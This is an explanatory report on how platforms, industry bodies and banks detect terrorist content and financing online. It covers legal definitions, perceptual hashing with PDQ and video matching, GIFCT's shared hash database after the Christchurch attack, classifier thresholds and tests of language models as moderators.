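# Using AI to detect terrorist content and financing online: methods, accuracy and oversight

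## What are terrorist content and terrorist financing, and who looks for them online?

Terrorist content is material that incites or glorifies terrorism, recruits for it or teaches people how to carry it out, such as an execution video, a bomb-making manual or a post praising an attacker. Terrorist financing means providing or collecting money or other assets for terrorist acts, groups or individuals. Companies and public authorities use software to look for both online because nobody could read or watch everything people post. *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, by Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells, reports that users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute and that Facebook removed more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022. Terrorist content also appears on small services. Between November 2020 and January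 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps smaller platforms, found it on 187 platforms, 78 of them small or very small, though its searches concentrate on services of that size.

### Defining terrorist content

No definition of terrorism is universally accepted. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Defining terrorism* (2026), a guide for national parliaments, traces attempts to write one back to a League of Nations treaty of 1937, which never took effect because only the British Government of India ratified it. UN member states still have not finished a comprehensive convention. One disputed question is whether people fighting for liberation or independence can be terrorists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council nevertheless required every state to make terrorism a serious crime, and governments wrote their own definitions. The legal scholar Ben Saul found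 more than a hundred definitions in treaties, national laws and academic works.

Saul, now the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, proposed a common definition in January 2026. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) reports that delegations at the Human Rights Council broadly agreed that the world needs a precise one. Agreeing on the wording will be harder. One exclusion in the proposal, reproduced in ACHRS's *Human Rights Council defining terrorism to respect and protect human rights* (2026), covers acts intended to establish or re-establish democracy, and many armed movements describe their own violence in those terms.

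Platforms, police and banks cannot wait for a treaty, so they work from lists and rules. The UN's 1267 list, named after a 1999 Security Council resolution, covers people and organisations associated with Al-Qaida and ISIL, also known as Islamic State. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026) restates that states must freeze their assets, bar them from travelling and deny them arms. A bank can quickly check a customer's name against the list. The list is much less useful to a moderator reviewing a video, because it contains no test for content. It also excludes white supremacist groups with no link to Al-Qaida or ISIL, even if they have killed many people.

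The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) defines the material itself. An item is terrorist content if it does any of the following:

- incites terrorist offences, directly or by glorifying terrorist acts, and so causes a danger that someone will commit one;
- solicits someone to commit or contribute to an offence;
- solicits someone to take part in a terrorist group;
- gives instruction in weapons or other methods for the purpose of an offence;
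- threatens to commit an offence.

FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, explains that the offences come from a 2017 directive. Macdonald and colleagues point out that, under the directive, taking part in a group includes knowingly funding its crimes. An appeal for donations can therefore be terrorist content. The regulation exempts material published for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism, and it requires an assessment of the "true purpose" of publication. If a group on the EU's terrorist list produced the item, that is an important factor in the assessment but does not settle it. The regulation does not cover private messages or payment services.

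Platform rules typically combine a list of terrorist groups with limits on what users may post about them. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, defines a terrorist organisation as a non-state actor that carries out, advocates or substantially supports planned violence to coerce a population, government or international organisation for a political, religious or ideological aim. The violence must harm civilians or others not taking part in the fighting, or cause damage linked to such harm. The policy also covers groups on either of two US government terrorism lists. Users may not glorify, support or represent these groups, or display their symbols. Meta allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, but removes posts by default if the user's intent is unclear.

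The EU and Meta definitions differ on, for example, a photograph of a terrorist group's flag with no caption. The photograph contains no call to action or threat, so an authority would struggle to fit it under any of the EU's five headings, but Meta's rule clearly covers it. Meta justifies its broader rule by the risk of harm offline. The argument for a narrower definition is that vague definitions of terrorism are, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, among the most common sources of human rights violations in counter-terrorism.

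Governments and the UN also change their lists at different times. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian armed group that grew out of an Al-Qaida affiliate called the al-Nusra Front, led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and its leader became president. The United States dropped the group from one of its terrorism lists in July 2025, Britain lifted its ban in October and Canada followed in December, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights' *Delisting Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and al-Nusra from UN Sanctions* (2026). The Security Council took the president off the 1267 list in November 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It kept the group on the list until a vote on 27 February 2026, reported in Massoud's *UN Security Council removes Al Nusra Front and Hayat Tahrir* (2026). Britain lifted its own asset freeze on the al-Nusra Front only after that vote, with the FCDO's *Sanctions Notice*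 (2026) of 2 March. A second US designation lasted until August, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

So for some months Britain no longer banned the group but still applied sanctions to al-Nusra's money. Meta had to wait for the slowest of these processes, because under the criteria in its *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, no group can leave the company's list while it remains on either US terrorism list. Meta keeps its list secret for security and legal reasons, so outsiders cannot look up which groups it covers on a given day.

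### Defining terrorist financing

The law on terrorist financing has a firmer basis than the law on terrorist content. The United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999) makes it an offence to unlawfully and wilfully provide or collect funds, directly or indirectly, intending that they be used for a terrorist act or knowing that they will be. These acts include those prohibited by a set of earlier treaties, such as hijacking and hostage-taking. They also include any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians, or others taking no active part in an armed conflict, if its purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting. The convention in effect defines terrorism for the purpose of prohibiting its financing, although states had been unable to agree on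 a general definition.

Two features of the text matter for detection. It defines "funds" as assets of every kind, "however acquired", so the term covers a salary or a student loan as well as the proceeds of a robbery. It also doesn't require the prosecutor to show that anyone used the money for an attack. Later international standards also cover money for a terrorist group or an individual terrorist, even when the money isn't meant for a particular attack.

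Terrorist financing differs from money laundering, which banks built much of their monitoring to detect. Launderers try to make criminal money look legitimate, whereas money used to finance terrorism may come from legal sources. In that case the payment is criminal because of its purpose, which doesn't appear in the bank's records.

The sums are often small because many attacks cost little. Someone on an ordinary wage can afford a knife or a hired van. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, describes a growing threat from lone individuals, often young, who raise small amounts from legal sources and petty crime. FATF (2025) also points to cells that finance themselves, and notes that spending before politically motivated attacks is small and hard to see. Larger organisations need more money and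 draw on criminal proceeds and business investments. But a bank that looked only for large or obviously criminal transfers would miss the lone attacker, so FATF offers banks and authorities indicators that combine payment patterns with travel and social media activity.

### Who is looking, and what each can see

A donation appeal leaves traces in several places, and hardly anyone can see all of them. The table shows who can usually see which traces, though powers vary by country.

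| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Posts, the accounts behind them, their contacts and devices | Where money goes after a user leaves for a payment site | Remove posts, close accounts, alert police |
| Industry bodies | Hashes, links and alerts that they collect or that members share | The people behind the accounts | Pass warnings between companies |
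| Police referral units | Public posts and police intelligence | Account records, without a legal request | Ask a platform to review a post, open an investigation |
| Banks and payment firms | Names, amounts, dates, counterparties | The post that prompted a payment | Hold or refuse payments, report suspicions |
| Financial intelligence units | Reports from many firms, and from units abroad | Payments that no firm reported | Connect reports, pass cases to police |
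| Commercial intelligence vendors | Public websites, open channels, cryptocurrency records | Private messages, bank records | Sell alerts and analysis |
| Researchers | Public material and whatever data platforms release | Most removed posts and internal scores | Study groups, test claims |

The main industry body is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook (now Meta), YouTube, Microsoft and Twitter founded in 2017. It became an independent organisation in 2019. Banks report suspicious payments to national financial intelligence units, which also send information to firms. For example, a notice from Malta's unit, the FIAU, titled *FATF Report* (2025), pointed firms to the FATF's indicators. The units' worldwide association is the Egmont Group. White & Case's *The evolving threat of terrorist financing* cites a 2024 Egmont paper that lists fundraising through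 social media as one of six common ways of abusing non-profit organisations for terrorist ends.

### One post, from upload to frozen payment

In one hypothetical case, a public account on a large social network posts a photograph of a man holding the flag of the Meridian Brigade, a fictional armed group on both the EU and US terrorist lists. The caption reads "Winter is hard for our brothers. Give what you can." A link to a fundraising page appears below it.

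The network has the post as soon as it is uploaded, but everyone else has to come across it. An intelligence vendor's software might copy it an hour later while scanning public pages for the group's name, and a police officer might find it by searching.

The network first checks whether the picture matches known terrorist material. Its software computes a hash, a short string derived from the file that lets the company recognise the file without sharing it, and compares it with hashes of known material, including those that GIFCT members pool. With the simplest kind of hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so platforms generally use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike. Neither kind can find a match here, because the man took the photograph that morning.

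The post goes next to a classifier, a program that scores how likely an item is to belong to a category. This one learned from thousands of posts that human reviewers had labelled. It gives the post a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the flag in the photograph and the wording of the caption. The next step depends on the threshold, the score above which a system flags an item, removes it or sends it to a person. If the company automatically removes posts that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer, this post goes to a reviewer.

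Suppose also that the network scans a million posts that day and that 100 of them are terrorist content. The base rate, or how common the target is among everything scanned, is one in 10,000. At the 0.70 threshold the classifier flags 90 of the 100, so its recall, the share of items in the category that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent posts, so its false positive rate, the share of innocent items that it flags, is about 0.1%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the category, is 90 out of 1,090, or roughly 8%. Although the classifier flags only about one innocent post in a thousand, reviewers receive about eleven innocent posts for every terrorist one because innocent posts are so much more common.

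If the company raises the threshold to 0.95, the classifier might flag 50 of the terrorist posts and only 10 innocent ones. Precision would rise to 83%, but recall would fall to 50%.

Platforms more often publish the proactive rate, which is the share of removed items that the company found before any user reported them. Macdonald and colleagues cite a rate of roughly 98% for Facebook. The proactive rate does not measure accuracy, because it leaves out terrorist posts that nobody found and counts the software's removal of an innocent post as a success.

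A reviewer now opens the flagged photograph, the account and the link. Macdonald and colleagues explain that classifiers are poor at judging context and intention, so companies use most of them only to flag items for people to review. A journalist exposing the fundraiser might have posted the same photograph and received a similar score, but this account has published six similar appeals and no reporting. Under a rule like Meta's, the post is material support for a terrorist group, so the reviewer removes it.

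The police may not hear of the post, because Meta undertakes to notify them when it learns of a specific, imminent and credible threat to life, and a request for winter money does not clearly meet that standard. If a police unit had found the post first, it could have sent a referral, a non-binding request that the platform review the post under its own rules. An EU authority could instead have issued a removal order, which would have legally required the platform to take the post down within an hour.

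Meanwhile the fundraising page is still open, and the payment firm behind it does not know about the flag. The firm has processed forty transfers of between ten and thirty euros to a man who appears on no sanctions list. Name screening, which compares customers and payees with sanctions lists and databases of people considered risky, has therefore found no match. The firm has little reason to act until the platform, a vendor or the police t“tell” it about the link. It can then hold the money, where the law allows, and report its suspicion to the financial intelligence unit, which may find that two banks have already reported the same man.

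If the evidence shows that he collects for the Brigade, sanctions law requires the firm to freeze the funds. To convict him under the United Nations convention, a prosecutor must also prove what he intended or knew. The same test applies to the forty donors, so any who took the appeal for ordinary winter relief have committed no offence under the convention, though the firm's report may well name them.

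## How is known terrorist material recognised when it reappears?

The photograph of the man with the Meridian Brigade's flag matched nothing because nobody had hashed it before. Once the reviewer has removed it, the network can store its hash and look for the picture in later uploads. However, those uploads will often be different files, even though the picture looks the same. If a supporter sends the photograph through a messaging app and then posts it again, the app will probably have compressed it, which changes the file's data.

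A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes completely when a file is edited at all, so it would miss the second file. In *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, describes these hashes as having very high precision and low recall, meaning that they find only exact copies of a file. Companies still use them because they take little computation. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University in which a laptop computed MD5 hashes for 90% of images within 0.02 seconds each, while a perceptual hash usually took about 0.08 seconds. MD5 hashes are also quicker to search, because a computer can rule out 99.6% of non-matches after comparing eight bits, but has to read much more of a perceptual hash to decide whether two are similar.

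### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ is a perceptual hash for still images that Facebook, now Meta, developed for its own services and made public in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that the company hashed the terrorist propaganda it removed, using PDQ among other methods, and shared the hashes through GIFCT. The documentation for an independent version of the software, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), sets out the steps:

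1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to greyscale.
3. Blur it and reduce it to 64 by 64 pixels.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to fine. Keep the strengths of a 16-by-16 block of the broad patterns, which makes 256 numbers.
5. Find the median of the 256 numbers. Write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others.

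These steps throw away colour and fine texture and keep the broad arrangement of light and dark. In the Brigade photograph, the dark shape of the flag against a pale sky would affect the hash, but the weave of the cloth would not. Compression mostly alters fine detail, so it changes few of the 256 bits.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ, called the Hamming distance. The short strings 10110010 and 10100011, for example, differ in the fourth and eighth positions, so the distance between them is 2. Meta recommends treating two pictures as a match if the distance is 31 or less, according to pkg.go.dev, whereas Dalins and colleagues give the cut-off as 30. The discrepancy hardly matters because a distance of exactly 31 almost never occurs. The median splits the 256 numbers in half, so a normal PDQ hash has as many ones as zeros, and two such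 hashes can differ only in an even number of places.

Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from child abuse investigations, where police face the same problem of altered copies. Converting an image to another format left the hash unchanged in about 95% of cases and within the cut-off in 99.96%. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) used ordinary photographs from Flickr. Heavy compression changed between two and three bits of the hash on average, and enlarging a picture by half changed about six. The supporter's compressed copy of the Brigade photograph would therefore almost certainly match.

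PDQ is less reliable when edits cover, remove or rearrange part of a picture. Both studies found that such edits often pushed a copy past the cut-off even though a person would recognise it immediately, and some users make them to avoid detection. A platform can store extra hashes for the altered versions it expects. Dalins and colleagues found that this brought altered copies closer to the original, but the platform would also have to raise the cut-off to nearly 60, which would slow searches and produce more false matches.

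### Where false matches come from

Unrelated pictures almost never match by chance. Their hashes behave much like two series of 256 coin tosses. The bits at each position differ half the time, so the expected distance is 256 × ½ = 128. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. A distance of 31 is about twelve standard deviations below the average, and if the bits were independent coin tosses, the chance of a distance that low would be about one in 10<sup>37</sup>. A platform that compared a billion uploads a day with two million hashes would typically wait far longer than the age of the universe for such a match.

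McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs of real photographs. The average distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation about 8, as the coin-toss model predicts. However, the closest pair differed by only 10 bits, which coin tosses would essentially never produce in 50 million attempts. The pair may have been two versions of one photograph, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates, or two pictures with very little in them.

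Pictures with little detail, such as a black frame or a blank wall, are one source of error. They give the transform almost nothing to measure, so the hash is unreliable. PDQ therefore gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, and Meta recommends discarding the hash if the score is 49 or lower. A company that skips this check risks matching unrelated pictures because they both have little detail.

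A wrong entry in the database can do more damage. Suppose a reviewer mistakes a lawful political party's flag for the Brigade's and adds a photograph of a party rally. Every later copy of that photograph will match at a distance close to zero and be wrongly identified as terrorist material. A stricter cut-off would not help, because the software has recognised the picture correctly and the error was the reviewer's.

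Lawful reuse of an image causes errors even when the entry is correct. If a newspaper prints the Brigade photograph above an article on illegal fundraising, the picture's hash will still match, because PDQ processes only the image. Someone has to look at the whole post to apply the EU's or Meta's exception for journalism. So even a good result in a laboratory test of PDQ cannot show how often a platform that relies on it removes lawful posts.

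### Video hashing and the Christchurch attack

Facebook released a video method, TMK+PDQF, together with PDQ. As Dalins and colleagues describe it, the software samples a video at 15 frames per second and calculates PDQ's 256 numbers for each frame, without reducing them to ones and zeros. It then averages these numbers in two ways. The first, a simple average of all the frames, takes up about one kilobyte and allows a quick comparison of two videos, scored from −1 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the software compares the second, a much larger set of averages that also reflects the order of events, and again requires 0.7. In the Australian test, which used 3,366 videos, the method recognised every copy after a change of format or a reduction in data rate, but did much worse after heavier editing.

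Because TMK+PDQF summarises a whole video, it is poor at finding a short clip inside a longer one. Meta describes a newer method, vPDQ, as matching two videos by the amount of similar frames they share. That should make excerpts easier to find, including those in a news bulletin.

A terrorist attack five months before the release showed why platforms needed better video matching. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Hash matching could not have stopped the broadcast, because there was no earlier copy to match. In Facebook's own account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019) reports that the live video had fewer than 200 views and that the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. The original had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, within minutes of hearing from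 the police. By then a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

Facebook hashed the video and began blocking copies. In the first 24 hours it stopped more than 1.2 million at upload, about four in five of the copies it found, and removed about 300,000 others after users had posted them. The true share blocked must have been lower, because this figure leaves out the unknown number of copies that Facebook missed. *Broken Promises*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, found copies still on Facebook a year later. It also notes that Facebook later reported removing 4.5 million items in total.

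The company identified more than 800 visually distinct variants. Rosen attributes some of them to a core group who kept editing the video to defeat detection. Many other people made matching harder without meaning to, by filming a television with a phone or recording their computer screen, and some websites re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Dividing the 1.5 million copies from the first day by 800 gives an average of fewer than 1,900 copies per variant, so hashing one new variant could stop many uploads, but only after someone had found it.

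When the picture had changed too much to match, Facebook tried matching the soundtrack. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that the company used audio technology to find screen recordings and shared more than 800 distinct videos with other companies through GIFCT. Four years later, Thorley still listed audio as a gap in GIFCT's system.

Facebook banned the video outright, even in news reports and posts meant to raise awareness, so its software did not need to distinguish lawful reuse, such as journalism, from posts by supporters. One reason for the strict rule was that television channels and news sites had broadcast the footage, which Rosen names as one cause of its spread. But Rosen also acknowledges that some people shared the video to condemn the violence, and the ban applied to them too.

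### How companies share hashes through GIFCT

Without a shared database, each company would have had to find the Christchurch variants for itself. When a GIFCT member finds terrorist content, it computes the hash on its own systems and adds the hash to GIFCT's database, with labels that describe the material. Other members search the database for matches with content on their services. The original file stays with the company that found it, and members share no user data.

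At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes, according to GIFCT. They represented about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 PDF documents. There are more hashes than items partly because the database supports several kinds of hash, including exact ones. It also uses a text-matching method for PDFs, so a copy of an attacker's manifesto can match after small changes to the wording.

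Twenty-four companies and services, including YouTube, X, Discord and Dropbox, had connected to the database or were connecting to it. To get access, members must sign an information-sharing agreement and follow a code of conduct. GIFCT had 33 members in total at the time. Seven more joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

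The rules on what members may add have broadened. At first the database accepted only images and videos from groups and people on the UN's 1267 list. In 2019 GIFCT began to include footage that attackers had livestreamed or recorded. After a review (GIFCT, 2021), it added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and links to such material. Member companies define terrorism differently, so GIFCT focuses its criteria on severe content on which they largely agree.

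About 91% of the hashes carry a label for the type of behaviour. Of these, 76% concern the glorification of terrorist acts, 17% graphic violence, 5% recruitment and instruction, and 2% imminent, credible threats. The large share for glorification matters for accuracy because whether a post glorifies an attack often depends on who published it and what they wrote alongside it.

GIFCT also has an emergency procedure, the Incident Response Framework, for attacks that produce online material. GIFCT alerts its members and, if the perpetrator has livestreamed or recorded the violence, creates a dedicated label under which members can share hashes. In practice it has used its highest level of response, the Content Incident Protocol, for livestreamed attacks, and a lower one, called a Content Incident, when attackers released recordings afterwards. A third, more basic level covers sharing information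 about an attack without a dedicated label for hashes.

GIFCT activated the procedure 21 times between 2019 and the end of 2024, including seven times in 2024. In 2025 it revised the framework to make responses more flexible, and it activated the procedure 14 times that year. Because the rules changed, the increase alone does not show that attackers were publishing more footage.

About 13% of all hashes in the database relate to these incidents. Christchurch accounts for 31% of those, or roughly 90,000 hashes. The largest share, 40%, comes from a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022. These totals include different kinds of hash for the same item, so they don't give the number of variants, but they show how much of the database one widely copied video can take up.

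GIFCT leaves each member to decide how to use the hashes and whether matching content breaks its own rules, so a match does not trigger removal through GIFCT. A company may send every match to a reviewer or set its software to delete matches automatically. After the Christchurch attack, for example, Facebook automatically removed videos that resembled the original. GIFCT's assurance is accurate about the database, but a user's protection from a mistaken match depends on how each platform sets up its system.

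### A smaller list with one curator

Tech Against Terrorism, which helps smaller platforms, keeps a separate list. It archives terrorist material itself and computes hashes from the archive, whereas GIFCT pools the findings of many companies and holds none of the originals. On an undated page, Tech Against Terrorism says that the archive holds 53,990 files and that it has hashed 213,512 pieces of content. Staff and machine-learning software classify the material before it goes on the list.

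This arrangement lets the organisation check the archived file if somebody disputes an entry. In GIFCT's system, the contributing company may have deleted the original because privacy law limits how long it can keep the file, and then nobody can re-examine the content behind the hash. GIFCT gives this as one reason why members withdraw hashes. The drawbacks of relying on a single organisation are that it sees less material than two dozen large services do, and that any errors of judgement in its classification affect the whole list.

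Tech Against Terrorism considers hash sharing against terrorism underdeveloped, noting that databases of child abuse images often contain millions of hashes. It wants list providers to pool their work. It says terrorist lists are harder to build because groups publish irregularly and through controlled channels, and because whether an item breaks the law or a platform's rules often depends on context. This dependence on context is also a reason for caution about expanding lists quickly, since new entries help catch propaganda only if the items were classified correctly.

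### Criticism of the GIFCT database, and the reforms

Critics worry most about errors spreading between services. If one company wrongly hashes a protest video, up to two dozen services may find and remove it, and its owner may never learn why. In *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, summarises a discussion it held. The summary warns that Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages are more likely to face wrongful enforcement, that small platforms have less capacity to review matches, and that removed material may be impossible to recover even if it has value as evidence, for instance of war crimes.

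GIFCT relies partly on its members to find mistakes. A member that reviews a match can record whether it agrees with the label and with the decision to include the item. At the end of 2024, only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback, leaving companies that matched the others without a second opinion in the database. Nearly all of the feedback was positive, which is mildly encouraging, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate because members choose which hashes to comment on.

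There have been other checks on the database. Thorley reports that in 2022 GIFCT took over management of the database, reviewed a sample of hashes for the first time and published the code of conduct. In 2024 it convened a working group led by researchers from START, a US research consortium on terrorism, with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. According to GIFCT (2025), the group produced recommendations on transparency and accuracy, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025. Members also deleted hashes they judged unnecessary, and the total number of hashes fell slightly in 2024 even though the number of distinct items grew by 38,000.

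This is more scrutiny than critics sometimes acknowledge, but it is not an independent audit, because GIFCT set up the START review and its members took part. Outside researchers still cannot search the database, and a list of hashes would be of little use to them without the original pictures and videos. GIFCT has good reasons to keep the material private, since publishing it would spread propaganda and the files may show victims or identify users. Thorley mentions signs that AI systems can partly reconstruct images from some kinds of hash, although GIFCT says in its current description of the database that this is impossible. If reconstruction is possible, publishing the hashes alone could expose people. As a compromise, vetted auditors could examine a random sample of the original files on the companies' premises and publish an error rate without releasing the files.

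Critics have also faulted the database for concentrating on Islamist groups, a focus that followed directly from its original reliance on the 1267 list. GIFCT commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess its effect on human rights, and the assessment appeared in 2021. According to GIFCT, BSR found that many of the people consulted saw the database's narrow scope as part of a wider bias in counter-terrorism, with too much attention to Islamist material and too little to white supremacist material. GIFCT accepted the point and presents later changes to its rules partly as a response.

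The published figures only partly show whether the balance has changed. Three far-right attacks, in Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle, account for 57% of the hashes with incident labels, but only 13% of the database has such labels, so the three attacks make up about 7% of the whole. GIFCT breaks down the rest by behaviour, not ideology. A breakdown by ideology would show how far the wider rules have changed what companies share, though it would not settle the argument, because Islamist groups may have produced more propaganda.

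BSR also recommended that GIFCT expand its board beyond the four founding companies. GIFCT's review of the year, *2025* (2025), reports that members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026 and links the change to that recommendation. The new seats give other companies a say in how GIFCT runs the database, but not the people whose posts it affects. An advisory committee with members from civil society and government can make recommendations.

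One participant in the Global Network Initiative discussion argued that not using hash sharing probably poses greater human rights risks than using it, particularly for protecting children and preventing violence. The Christchurch attack supports the practical case for automated matching, since reviewers could not have watched 1.2 million uploads in a day. Participants in the discussion also called for human review of high-risk matches, independent oversight and a way for users to challenge mistakes.

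GIFCT requires its members to handle appeals from users, but if a platform restores a wrongly removed video, the video's hash can remain in the shared database and match again on other platforms. To get the hash removed, the platform would have to record its disagreement, and the company that added the hash would then have to decide whether to withdraw it.

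## How does software judge material it has not seen before?

A platform needs a classifier to assess a photograph, post or video that matches no known hash. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, but some newer ones work from a written policy.

Some posts are hard to judge because they could mean two things. Suppose that a week after the network removed the Meridian Brigade's appeal, another account writes: "The Brigade is collecting for the winter again. The page is back up." It adds a link to the fundraising page and a new photograph of the flag. The post could be a local journalist's warning or a supporter's advertisement.

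### Building a classifier from labelled examples

To build a classifier, developers collect examples of terrorist content and of ordinary content, have people label them, and convert each one into a list of numbers. A program then searches for a rule that separates the two groups, and the developers test the rule on examples they kept out of training.

In *A robust feature engineering approach for Arabic extremist content detection*, Ibraheem (2026) followed these steps with 44,007 Arabic tweets. The extremist tweets were collected using keywords and hashtags associated with extremism, and the others came from news channels, research pages and ordinary conversation. An existing classifier helped with the first round of labelling, and Arabic-speaking specialists then reviewed the results over two and a half months. They labelled 21,502 tweets as extremist and 22,505 as not extremist.

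The simplest way to turn a tweet into numbers is to count its words. In one version of Ibraheem's data, each tweet became a list of 63,594 numbers, one for every word in the training tweets, nearly all of them zero. A common formula, TF-IDF, gives rare words more weight. It multiplies a word's count in the post by log(N/n), where N is the number of posts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 posts, with base-10 logarithms, a word found in 5,000 posts has a weight of about 0.3, and a word found in only ten has a weight of 3.

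Training sets a second number for each word, positive if the word points towards extremism and negative if it points away. The classifier adds up the results to get a score. Ibraheem's best method, a linear support vector machine, sets the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. It labelled about 81% to 82% of tweets correctly, while guessing would get about 50% on such an even mix.

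A word-count classifier would probably give the ambiguous Brigade post a high score, because "Brigade", "collecting" and "winter" also occur in appeals that reviewers have removed. It ignores word order, so it cannot identify who is asking for money. It would also give similar scores to "Give to the Brigade" and "Do not give to the Brigade", since the two differ only in very common words, which developers often delete before training.

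The last step is to choose the threshold. Developers run the classifier on the posts they held back and calculate precision and recall at each possible cut-off. They then have to decide how bad each kind of error is. If the score *p* were a true probability, flagging an item would be worthwhile whenever *p* × (cost of a miss) was greater than (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). The threshold would therefore be:

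cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a company considers missing a bomb-making manual nine times worse than sending an innocent post to a reviewer, it should flag every post that scores above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. If it considers wrongly deleting a post nine times worse than leaving terrorist content up, it should automatically delete only posts that score above 0.9.

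Scores are often not true probabilities. In the earlier example, only about 8% of the posts that scored above 0.70 were terrorist content. A classifier trained on a set that is half extremist, like Ibraheem's, tends to score posts too high for a platform where such material is rare. The company therefore needs to set its threshold using a labelled sample of its own traffic.

### Models that take context into account

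Most newer text classifiers use a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word by numbers that depend on the words around it. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned general patterns of language, often by predicting hidden words in a large body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of labelled posts. A fine-tuned transformer could distinguish "the Brigade is collecting" from a direct request for money, provided its training posts included both. But if it receives only the text, it will give the same score to a journalist and a supporter who post the same words.

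A large language model can judge a post by the platform's rules without first learning from labelled posts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which a single prompt contains the task, the policy, the post and information about the account. The model returns a label, a probability that the post breaks the policy and a written explanation.

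When the rules change, a language model that applies a written policy is easier to update than a classifier. A classifier trained on posts that reviewers labelled in 2023 may have learned to treat the name of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham as evidence of terrorism. After governments took the group off their lists, the classifier's developers would have had to relabel posts and train it again, whereas a company using a language model could edit the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which presents a model designed to work from a written policy, recommends this approach for new or changing harms, subtle cases and companies with too few examples to train a good classifier.

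The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 attacks, tested that model on terrorist and violent extremist text in April 2026. The foundation works with ROOST, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed to provide free safety tools. For the test, it wrote a policy with eight prohibited categories, including recruitment, attack instructions and material support, and applied it to 170 items. The model caught 114 of the 126 prohibited items, a recall of 90.5%, and wrongly flagged none of the 44 permitted ones. The results accompany the foundation's *Approaches to Defining Terrorism and Violent Extremism* (2026).

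The lack of false positives is encouraging, but 44 items are too few to show that the rate is close to zero. A model that wrongly flagged 7% of innocent posts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 44. The foundation's own experts decided how to interpret the policy, so the test measures how well the model agreed with them, and other experts might interpret the policy differently.

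Five of the 12 misses involved lesser-known groups that the model did not recognise. In four others, it identified possible harm but rated it as less serious than the experts did. Two more looked harmless, for example because the author had presented support for a group as a community event or political activity. Recall was lowest for recruitment, where the model caught 12 of 17 items. An obscure group asking for winter money could be missed both because its name is unfamiliar and because its request looks innocent. The foundation suggests giving the model a reference list of groups and attackers, but only as one signal among several.

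Its policy allows journalism if the context is explicit and clear, and a person should review such cases. The exception does not cover invitations to fund a terrorist group, so the model would have to classify the link in the ambiguous Brigade post as an invitation or not. A profile showing years of local reporting would help if the company included it in the prompt, but the word "reporter" alone would be weak evidence because a supporter could type it too.

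A larger test, though without a category for terrorism, used posts from the social network Bluesky. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts by hand under Bluesky's rules, including 1,000 chosen at random, of which 27 broke the rules. On the random posts the systems performed as follows:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
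| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 55% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 31% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 (Google, free to download) | 42% | 67% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% |

The language models found far more prohibited posts than Bluesky's system but also made more mistakes. How cautiously Bluesky sets its system may explain part of the difference. The test included only 27 prohibited posts, so each one changes recall by almost four percentage points, and small gaps between models mean little. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since the test.

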